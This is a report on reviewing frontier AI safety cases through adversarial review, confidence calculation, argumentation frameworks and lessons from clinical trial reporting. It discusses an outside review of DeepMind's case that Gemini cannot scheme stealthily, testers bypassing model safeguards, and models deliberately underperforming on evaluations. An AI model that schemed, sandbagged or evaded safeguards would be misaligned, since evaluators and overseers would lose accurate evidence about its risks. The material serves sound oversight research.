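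Barrett and colleagues propose that a safety case be challenged in three rounds: by the team writing it, by colleagues who aren't involved in it, and by outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, in which opposing lawyers argue as strongly as they can and their biases partly cancel out. They also mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But prosecutors and defence lawyers can usually examine the same evidence, whereas outside reviewers of an AI model may see much less than its developer does.

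The process can reveal mistakes in the argument as well as in the tests. A checklist by Barrett and colleagues includes the possibility that "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. A developer could then show that K gives no uplift in the loose sense and wrongly conclude that it gives none in the strict sense.

At the end, an evaluator can write a "sentencing statement", an idea Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby. It contains the evaluator's judgement on the top claim, the reasons for that judgement, the doubts the evaluator explored, and the evidence that could have disproved the claim. This would be a good place for a verdict, since several reviewers could each write a statement about the same argument and include their own risk thresholds.

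### Putting a number on confidence

Confidence in a safety case is different from the risk it describes. A developer may claim that K's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 and be only 95% confident in the argument for that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining the two:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂,

where *P* is the probability that the argument is right, *R*₁ is the risk if it is right and *R*₂ is the risk without it. Suppose K's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A reviewer whose limit is 2 in 10,000 would reject K, although the developer's own estimate is within that limit. Confidence of 99% would be just enough.

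Such high confidence is hard to reach by multiplying the confidence in each part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small piece of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, including the side-claims. If all seven must hold and they are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of confidence in each. Illustrative values between 60% and 90% gave an overall confidence of 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

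Multiplying also penalises thoroughness, since every additional claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both methods but now reserve them for special cases. In their new approach, the formula depends on how the claims are related. For example, two different checks for the same fault can raise confidence, while an average may suit claims that cover separate circumstances.

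Graydon and Holloway examined twelve earlier proposals for calculating confidence and constructed counterexamples to nine of them. Of the other three, two had no worked example to build on and one had an unsuitable example. In one counterexample, an argument for a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards. Cutting confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. Another method could give high confidence even if one of many claims had almost no support.

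The evidence for the proposals was thin. One team compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but had used the same data to set the formulas. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

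Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples because reviewers check the logic first. A reviewer with 0.01% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. This check deals with the extreme cases but relies on the reviewer to notice the weak claim. It also doesn't show that conclusions given 95% confidence would be correct 95% of the time. Showing that would require a record of many safety cases and their outcomes. For now, the numbers are more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for comparing with a risk threshold.

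### An outside review of a frontier AI case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. On DeepMind's theory, to do this a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini fell short. Six reviewers worked on the case for about a day a week over three months.

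The reviewers immediately found that the tolerance was undefined, because DeepMind hadn't specified what it meant by "severe harm" and had written elsewhere that society should decide. They defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A vague term differs from an open parameter because readers can't tell which values the evidence is supposed to cover.

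The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's theory. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth, so a model with access to important systems might not need much either. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

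The reviewers judged the tests using the idea behind likelihood ratios, but reported grades in words because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. Separate grades show that the argument weakens between the tasks and real use, which a single confidence figure would have hidden.

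The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original. In these, the team challenged DeepMind's use of the tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its focus on the model without similar assurance about the company's own processes. To avoid groupthink, the reviewers recommend that others each assess the risks and weakest points before reading the developer's assessment or talking to one another.

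Reviewers disagree about how to treat unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) leaves some open in its example case and warns against treating them as evidence that the case will fail. That case relies mostly on oversight and other safeguards, so doubts that would defeat an inability argument on its own matter less. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues are stricter and want someone to assess, communicate and explicitly accept the risk from every remaining defeater. DeepMind listed several important defeaters and stated that its argument would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable, so the reviewers could only assume that the company had accepted it.

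## Formal argumentation frameworks that allow for different audiences

Safety cases record doubts about a claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an extension of the GSN notation that lets engineers mark parts of an argument as defeated. Reviewers still have to work out which claims to accept when one objection answers another. Formal argumentation, a field of AI research, has rules for this. One branch also includes methods for calculating how the result depends on the reader's values, so reviewers with different priorities could work from the same map of the arguments about a model.

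### Arguments that survive together

Most of this work builds on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It doesn't represent the arguments' content. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends itself, meaning that whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set. It represents a position that someone could consistently hold.

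In Dung's first example, two people whose countries are at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first speaker complains that the second's government doesn't recognise theirs, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing attacks this argument, so it defeats the reply, and the first speaker's two arguments form the only preferred extension. The second speaker could reopen the dispute by attacking the accusation. The result follows from the arguments made so far, but it is not evidence that the accusation is true.

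Some disputes have more than one preferred extension. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. The two arguments attack each other, and each forms a preferred extension on its own. A more cautious reader can use the grounded extension. To build it, the reader starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then keeps adding the arguments that this set defends until there are none left to add. In the Nixon example, the grounded extension is empty because each argument has an attacker.

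### Attacks that fail for some audiences

In Dung's framework, an accepted argument defeats everything it attacks. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) argues that this doesn't suit disputes about what to do. For example, one person may want to raise taxes to promote equality, while another wants to lower them to promote enterprise. They may agree about the effects of both policies and consider both aims good, but disagree about which aim matters more.

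A value-based framework labels each argument with the value it promotes, and each audience ranks the values in its own way. If argument A attacks argument B, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks B's value above A's, so it succeeds if the two values are the same or the audience hasn't ranked them. After deleting the failed attacks, a reader can apply Dung's definitions to the rest. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives for every audience, subjectively acceptable if it survives only for some, and indefensible if it survives for none.

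Bench-Capon treats facts as a value that every audience ranks first. He argues that people may choose between values, but that rejecting a fact because of one's values would be wishful thinking.

Audiences can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. In Bench-Capon's main example, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. The first argument is that saving a life justifies this. A second attacks the first, because taking the insulin violates Carla's property rights. A third attacks the second, because Hal can compensate her. A fourth attacks the third, because nobody should die for being too poor to pay. People who rank life above property accept the first argument because the property objection can't defeat it. People who rank property above life also accept it, but unlike the first group they insist on compensation, because for them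 that is what defeats the objection.

### A release decision in four arguments

Suppose K's developer runs a new test in which the model helps novices plan a damaging cyberattack. Ruth and Omar, the reviewers with different risk thresholds, agree on four arguments about whether to release the model.

| Argument | Value | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| H: Withhold K, because the test showed that it helps people do harm | Caution | R |
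| R: Release K, because defenders need it to find and repair security flaws | Benefit | H |
| E: The test left out K's production safeguards | Fact | H |
| F: Testers have since bypassed those safeguards | Fact | E |

Nothing attacks F, so F is accepted. E and F are both facts, so F's attack on E succeeds and E is rejected. That leaves H and R, which attack each other. Without values, the preferred extensions are {F, H} and {F, R}, and the grounded extension is {F}.

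For this decision, Ruth ranks caution above benefit, so H's attack on R succeeds and R's attack on H fails. She accepts {F, H} and withholds K. Omar ranks benefit above caution, so he accepts {F, R} and releases K. F is objectively acceptable, H and R are subjectively acceptable, and E is indefensible. A third reviewer who hasn't ranked caution and benefit would still have both preferred extensions, and so no verdict.

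Now suppose someone discovers that the bypass worked only on an outdated version of the safeguards, and call this factual argument G. If nothing attacks G, it defeats F. E is then accepted again and defeats H for both reviewers, because facts outrank caution. No undefeated argument now attacks R, so Ruth accepts release even though her values haven't changed.

The testers might dispute G, and then F and G would attack each other. Both are factual claims, so no ranking of values can settle the dispute, and each reviewer has to consider both possibilities.

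| State of the evidence about the bypass | Ruth, caution first | Omar, benefit first |
|---|---|---|
| F stands | F, H: withhold | F, R: release |
| G refutes F | G, E, R: release | G, E, R: release |
| F and G attack each other | F, H or G, E, R: undecided | F, R or G, E, R: release |

Another attempt to bypass the safeguards could therefore change Ruth's verdict but not Omar's. If the developer wants to persuade Ruth, it should investigate the bypass before arguing about values. Bench-Capon gives similar advice, because otherwise a determined opponent can resist an argument by choosing the version of the facts that suits them.

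Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, analyse a graph of the same shape and measure agreement between two people as the share of arguments that both accept or both reject. While F stands, Ruth and Omar agree about E and F but not about H and R, so their agreement is 2/4, or 50%. Adding one more undisputed fact would raise the figure to 60% without bringing them any closer to agreeing on whether to release K.

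### Proof standards in the Carneades model

A value-based graph cannot express that an argument is good but not good enough. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) addresses this with proof standards, which specify how well the arguments must support a statement before someone may accept it. The model, which is also a computer program, sets out the arguments for and against each statement and counts only those whose premises hold.

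The original version has three standards. "Scintilla of evidence" requires at least one usable argument for the statement. "Best argument" requires one that takes priority over every usable argument against it. "Dialectical validity" requires a usable argument for the statement and none against it. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that these match the standards courts use.

A later version of Carneades adds standards named after legal ones and lets an audience weight each argument between 0 and 1. A statement meets "preponderance of the evidence" if the strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest one against it. "Clear and convincing evidence" also requires the strongest argument for it to exceed a minimum weight and to outweigh the strongest one against it by a minimum margin. Suppose Ruth and Omar consider the statement that K's safeguards stop novices from getting meaningful help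 with cyberattacks, and agree on these invented weights.

| Argument | Side | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| K refused nearly all harmful requests in a large test | For | 0.7 |
| Outside engineers examined the safeguards and found no serious flaw | For | 0.5 |
| Skilled testers bypassed the safeguards within two days | Against | 0.6 |
| Similar safeguards failed on an older model | Against | 0.3 |

The statement meets the preponderance standard because the strongest supporting argument weighs 0.7 and the strongest opposing argument weighs 0.6. For clear and convincing evidence, suppose the minimum weight is 0.5 and the minimum margin is 0.3. The supporting argument has enough weight, but its margin is only 0.1, so the statement fails this standard. Omar could therefore accept the statement under the first standard while Ruth rejects it under the second, although they agree on every argument and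 every weight. They can also see that Ruth's standard would be met if the developer fixed the flaw behind the bypass and a new test confirmed the fix, because the strongest opposing argument would then weigh 0.3 and the margin would be 0.4.

The weights are not probabilities, so Ruth can't compare 0.7 with her 1% risk threshold. The rule also counts only the strongest argument on each side. This prevents a developer from winning by listing ten versions of the same test, but it also means that ten independent tests supporting the same conclusion count no more than the strongest one alone.

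When neither side meets the standard, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. With the weights above, there is no clear and convincing evidence either that the safeguards work or that they fail. Ruth should therefore withhold K if the developer has to prove that they work, as in a safety case, but release it if objectors have to prove that they fail.

Carneades can also divide the burden of proof within a single argument through different types of premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the start, while an assumption holds until someone questions it. An exception defeats the argument only if someone shows it applies. In a murder trial that Gordon and colleagues describe, the prosecution must support its claims of killing and malice, while the defence must raise self-defence as an exception.

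When a developer argues from a low test score, outsiders may object that the model underperformed on purpose. The type of premise determines who has to provide evidence. If deliberate underperformance is treated as an exception, outsiders have to provide evidence of it. If honest effort is treated as an assumption, they only need to question it, and the developer then has to support it. Gordon and colleagues suggest assigning the burden of proof to the side with better access to the evidence. For AI models, that is usually the developer, which has the transcripts and can run more tests.

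### Who draws the graph

Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree on which arguments to consider and which attacks exist. This is a large assumption for AI evaluations, because the developer often knows of objections that outsiders don't. If the developer left F out of K's graph, E would defeat H. Every audience would then accept release, as they do when G refutes F, even though nobody had refuted F.

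An author can also add arguments to get a particular result. Bench-Capon's earlier *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) includes a guide to doing this for graphs with two values, showing which argument to attack, and with which value, to make a conclusion acceptable to everyone or to no one. The guide would help honest reviewers find the weakest point in a case, but it would equally help a company make its release look unavoidable.

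Even an honest author may overlook an argument. When G refutes F, Ruth has to accept release, but only because the graph contains no other reason to withhold K. She could add the argument that nobody has properly tested K with its current safeguards. If this argument also promotes caution, and it and R attack each other, she can withhold K again. A graph should therefore remain open to additions, and readers shouldn't treat "acceptable to everyone" as final.

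Leaving out an attack can produce contradictory verdicts. Suppose the author records H's attack on R but forgets that R also attacks H. Omar ranks benefit first, so H's attack fails, and as long as F stands, nothing defeats either argument. He would then accept both withholding K and releasing it. Kampik and Nieves' example includes an audience that also accepts two arguments even though one attacks the other. Software could check for such contradictions, but only if someone has specified that the two actions are incompatible.

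### Arguments that mix facts and values

An argument's label can affect the outcome as much as an attack can. When G refutes F, E defeats H for Ruth only because the graph labels E a fact. The test did leave out the safeguards, but whether this makes it a poor reason to withhold K is partly a judgement. Ruth might reject that judgement because a thief could remove the safeguards. If the graph's author labelled E with the value of benefit instead, E's attack on H would fail for Ruth and she would still withhold K. The author should therefore separate what the testers did from the claim about why it matters, so that Ruth can accept the first and challenge the second.

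H also mixes a test result with a policy of caution. Bench-Capon's framework allows one value per argument, but many arguments for release promote several. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the framework to allow more than one, but someone then has to decide how an audience compares two sets of values.

Rankings are crude even when the labels are right, because they ignore probabilities. Ruth's threshold is 1%, so she would release a model with a 0.1% probability of being dangerous, but a fixed ranking of caution above benefit would make her withhold it. Ruth and Omar therefore need a separate ranking for each decision, or arguments that include the numbers. In a graph this small, readers also learn little more from Ruth's ranking than that she would withhold K. They learn more when the same ranking has to settle many conflicts, because they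 can then check whether she applies it consistently.

### Computing cost

Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph. The problem becomes much easier once an audience has ranked the values. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and a program can find it in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of attacks.

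Checking every possible audience takes longer. Three values have six possible rankings, and *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) shows all six for its example. Ten values have more than 3.6 million. K's graph has only two possible rankings, because facts always come first. Reviewers can also state their own rankings, so that nobody has to calculate results for hypothetical ones. Disputed facts multiply the cases too. Ten independent disputes like the one between F and G would give 1,024 combinations.

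These numbers are manageable for graphs that people are likely to draw by hand. Researchers hold regular competitions for argumentation software, and in February Wallner (2026) announced the sixth competition's results in *ICCMA 2025*. Test graphs from the 2023 competition contained between 100 and about 200,000 arguments (*Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse*, 2026). For an AI evaluation with a few dozen arguments, people's time would probably cost far more than the computing, because someone has to write each argument and check each attack.

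### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Language models could reduce that work. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model draft the arguments and attacks, linking each argument to its source text, and that a separate program calculate which arguments stand. A doctor could then add that a patient can't safely take a proposed drug, and the program would update the recommendation. Existing prototypes work only in restricted settings. Models also do worse when a task takes several steps in a row, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether correcting a model's graph takes less time than working without it. The program's calculation is exact, but it can't correct false arguments or add missing ones.

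Several of the examples are medical. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want software to show doctors the evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. They use weighted graphs in which arguments can support as well as attack each other. In their simplified example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. Their paper is a research agenda, and they don't know whether existing methods keep such rankings stable when the weights change slightly. Stability would matter for AI safety, where many of the weights would be guesses.

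The closest use in AI evaluation is to test the arguments that models make. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without clear answers. An AI judge identified the type of argument each model used and asked the critical questions for that type. Two AI judges then scored the replies on whether the claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Two models that reached opposite verdicts could both score well, so the method separates the quality of a defence from the verdict it supports.

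The models generally defended themselves well, and when they failed, it was mostly because their reasons were insufficient. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning could be examined justified its answer with a different type of argument than it had used in its earlier reasoning. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, but both were among the nine models tested, so they sometimes judged their own answers. The study did not use attack graphs or audiences with different values.

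Value-based argumentation remains mostly theoretical. Kampik and Nieves mention uses in democratic decision-making and regulatory compliance, but describe them as somewhat "academic". *From Contexts to Values* (2026) extends the theory to a single set of attacks that can have different effects in different contexts. No published trial seems to have had reviewers use a value-based graph to assess a real AI evaluation. Such a trial could give several teams the same evaluation record, ask each to draw its own graph, and then apply the same value rankings to every graph. If the verdicts differed widely, who draws the graph would matter at least as much as its readers' values.

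## What clinical trials and drug regulators do

Nobody has yet given several teams the same AI evaluation record to see where their verdicts differ, but drug regulators do something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) often judge a drug from the same clinical trials, and each publishes its reasons. Both depend on medicine's system for recording evidence. Medicine has built up this system over decades, and researchers have measured how well parts of it work.

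### From a registered plan to a regulator's decision

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the treatment being tested or a placebo or different treatment. Before the trial starts, the researchers write a protocol and enter their plan in a public register, which dates the entry. The plan names a primary outcome, the main measurement they will use to judge the treatment, and usually several secondary outcomes.

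The date matters because researchers who measure enough outcomes will find a difference by chance. If a drug does nothing and a trial tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Readers who see only the significant outcome can't tell whether it is a false alarm or a real effect. If they can look up the plan, they can check whether the researchers chose that outcome in advance.

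When the trial ends, the company writes a clinical study report for regulators, often with thousands of pages of appendices. The regulator's staff review it, sometimes consult outside advisers, and decide whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use. The researchers also publish a much shorter journal article, which is what most doctors see. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* treats registration, reported results and individual patient data as three parts of one reporting system, so that a reader who doubts one part can check it against the others.

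Registration spread slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015. Registration may also have changed what trials find. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials with US government funding. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The main US register opened in 2000, which fits the idea that researchers had previously been choosing outcomes that made treatments look effective. But ordinary heart care also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

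### What a trial report has to include

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. STREAM applied the same approach to AI tests much later. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the latest version of CONSORT, which has 30 items, in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They surveyed 317 people about possible changes and then discussed the results with 30 experts. Most of those surveyed were statisticians and researchers, but 17 were patient representatives.

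Several items help readers detect selective reporting. Authors must say where to find the registration, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the patient data. They must define each outcome precisely, with its measure and time point, and explain any important change made after the trial began. A flow diagram shows how many people joined each group, how many received the treatment and how many the analysis included, with reasons for the losses.

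Harms now have their own item in the methods section, because researchers find fewer side effects if they wait for patients to complain than if they ask every patient about a fixed list. The results section must give all harms in each group. For yes-or-no outcomes, authors must report both relative and absolute effects. A drug that lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 halves the risk, but 10,000 people have to take it to prevent one stroke.

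Item 29 of the CONSORT checklist, near the end, is an interpretation that fits the results and balances benefits against harms. Authors can therefore include a verdict, but readers should already have the information they need to reach a different one. As with STREAM, a complete report can describe a poor study, so Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade study quality.

The CONSORT checklist seems to make trial reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the checklist caused the difference. Careful journals may be more likely to both endorse CONSORT and demand good reports.

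### Undeclared changes to outcomes

A public plan only helps if someone compares it with the results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials published over six weeks in 2015 by five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT. The team looked up each trial's planned outcomes, checked whether the article reported them, and wrote to the journal about any undeclared change. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change.

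Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter, though not all of these had serious problems. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new. Perhaps most worrying, 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, while *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they use their own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect a study's main results. Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, and CONSORT already allows them to if they declare the change, which takes only a sentence or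 two.

Later studies found similar problems. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that the primary outcome in the report differed from the one in the register for 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of the 104 reports justified the change. In gastroenterology, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials. The most common kind was a different time of assessment, which lets researchers pick the week in which a drug looked best.

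A discrepancy alone isn't evidence that researchers wanted a better result. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had checked the direction of the changes, and about half of them favoured significant results. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, reports that negative findings in stroke trials tended to go with missing outcomes and positive findings with added ones, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

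### Favourable wording

Authors can also report the planned outcome correctly but describe it misleadingly. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined this in 72 trials published in December 2006 that had found no significant difference on the primary outcome. Such a result gives authors little reason to present a treatment as beneficial, though it doesn't prove the treatment useless, because the trial may have been too small. The paper used the word "spin" for wording that presented the treatment as beneficial anyway, or that distracted readers from the main result, whatever the authors' motive.

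| Part of the article | Reports with spin, of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Results in the abstract | 27 (38%) |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 42 (58%) |
| Results in the main text | 21 (29%) |
| Conclusions in the main text | 36 (50%) |

Spin was much more common in the conclusions than in the results, both in the abstract and in the main text. Readers who skip to the conclusion therefore get the least reliable part, which supports recording results separately. But labeling a section "Results" doesn't keep interpretation out, since more than a quarter of those sections had spin too.

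The problem has persisted. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found spin in 31 of 59 trials from 2019 and 2020 that had non-significant primary outcomes.

### Study 329

Study 329 is the best-known case of a trial with two opposite verdicts. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began it in 1994 to test the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. Twelve centres in North America randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo, for a main phase of eight weeks. In 2001 a journal article with the psychiatrist Martin Keller as first author concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

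In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective. They followed the company's protocol, which had two primary outcomes. One was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a measure of depression that runs from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or to 8 or less.

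Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. The protocol had set a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter to patients, but scores fell only 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on the placebo. Response rates were 67% for paroxetine and 55% for the placebo. Neither outcome showed a statistically significant difference between the groups.

These numbers matched the company's own study report, so the two sides agreed on how patients had scored but disagreed about which scores counted. The 2001 article reported significant benefits on four outcomes, none of which was in the protocol or its amendments. According to the company's report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan and never received it. If the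 plan exists, the choice of outcomes was less suspicious than it looks, but the article still should have declared the change.

The article and the study report also compared each drug directly with the placebo. Under the protocol, the researchers should first have tested for any difference among the three groups, and compared pairs only if they found one. Le Noury and colleagues recognise that statisticians disagree about this rule, and published the paired comparisons in an appendix.

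On harms, the two sides disagreed about the evidence itself. The table shows each side's count of patients who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or who injured themselves.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had mostly recorded these events as "emotional lability", a term that few readers would connect with suicide. The reanalysts used a standard medical dictionary that stays closer to the doctors' original words. They also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs, and included one possible case in each of the imipramine and placebo groups. They note that a different reading of three patients' records would change the totals. Paroxetine still has the most cases in all three counts.

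Grouping side effects also hid harms. The 2001 article put psychiatric problems in a "nervous system" category with headaches and dizziness, and reported 115 such events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness accounted for 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15, and the ratio rises from less than 2 to about 4. The article also left out side effects that occurred in fewer than 5% of patients, which can exclude rare but serious ones.

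To check the company's summaries, Le Noury and colleagues needed the original forms doctors had filled in for each patient. GSK provided about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote computer system so slow that, in practice, one person did the reading. The team therefore examined the forms of 93 patients, mainly those who had left the trial. At least 1,000 pages were missing. The team still found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that the company's list had left out.

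Le Noury and colleagues disclose competing interests in their reanalysis. One of them had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents in a class action about the trial. To limit bias, they had GSK approve their analysis plan in advance and classified the harms without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also published their data, so readers who distrust them can repeat the work, which readers of the 2001 article could not do.

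The journal has been much slower to respond. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents. GSK has denied that the article was misleading, and its authors have denied that it was ghostwritten. The journal issued its first formal warning in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, criticised the notice for mentioning concerns without specifying them. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, while the journal's own review was still under way.

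### How far reanalysis can settle a dispute

Outsiders eventually saw an unusual amount of material from Study 329. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* sought patient data for 62 main studies behind European drug decisions and obtained them for only 10. The reanalysts reproduced the conclusions of all 10 and found no switching of primary outcomes. This is reassuring about those studies, but companies with solid results may be more willing to share data. The other 52 studies could be just as sound, but outsiders cannot check without the patient data.

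Regulators see more than journals do, and sometimes correct them. In June 2026, a journal retracted its article on a trial of Amgen's drug Tavneos after findings by the FDA (The Jerusalem Post, *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*). Even without a reanalysis, comparing journal articles with trial summaries can reveal large omissions. Le Noury and colleagues cite one such comparison for six psychiatric drugs, in which the articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides that the summaries reported.

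Reanalysing a trial's data also involves choices. The PACE trial tested talking therapy and gradual exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome and reported that both helped. A team led by Wilshire reanalysed part of the data and found no effect. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's researchers reply that Wilshire's team used a scoring method that the final analysis plan had replaced, dropped one of the four treatment groups, and over-corrected for multiple tests. They point out that, before that correction, both treatments had still beaten ordinary specialist care. Neither side persuaded the other, but they could identify the steps on which they disagreed.

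### Rating the evidence and the recommendation separately

Doctors often rely on guidelines that panels of experts write after reviewing many trials. Under GRADE, a widely used method that dates from 2000, the panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates the strength of its recommendation. *Ideometrics* lists benefits, harms, values, preferences and the use of resources among the factors that affect the strength of a recommendation.

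Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high certainty. The panel lowers the rating if, for example, the trials were biased, contradicted one another, included too few patients, or studied people unlike those the guideline is for. Evidence from other kinds of study usually starts at low certainty.

The two ratings can differ. Suppose excellent trials show that a drug prevents one stroke a year for every 1,000 people who take it, but patients have to visit a hospital every week. The panel can rate this evidence as high-certainty and still make only a weak recommendation, because many patients would reasonably refuse the drug. If a cheap and harmless antidote might save people from a deadly poison, the panel can strongly recommend it even on low-certainty evidence.

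GRADE keeps the two judgements in different tables, which helps people with different priorities use the same evidence. *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline* describes how a panel in the Eastern Mediterranean adapted American advice on treating arthritis. The panel obtained the files from the American evidence review, so it didn't have to repeat that work, and prepared its own Evidence to Decision tables. These cover matters such as cost and feasibility, which are likely to differ between the two regions even though the trials are the same.

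*Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* lists the main criteria in these tables. Here they are with questions a panel might ask about releasing K, the invented AI model.

| Criterion | Question about K |
|---|---|
| Priority of the problem | How badly do defenders need a better tool for finding security flaws? |
| Good and bad effects | How many flaws would K help to repair, and how many attacks would it make possible? |
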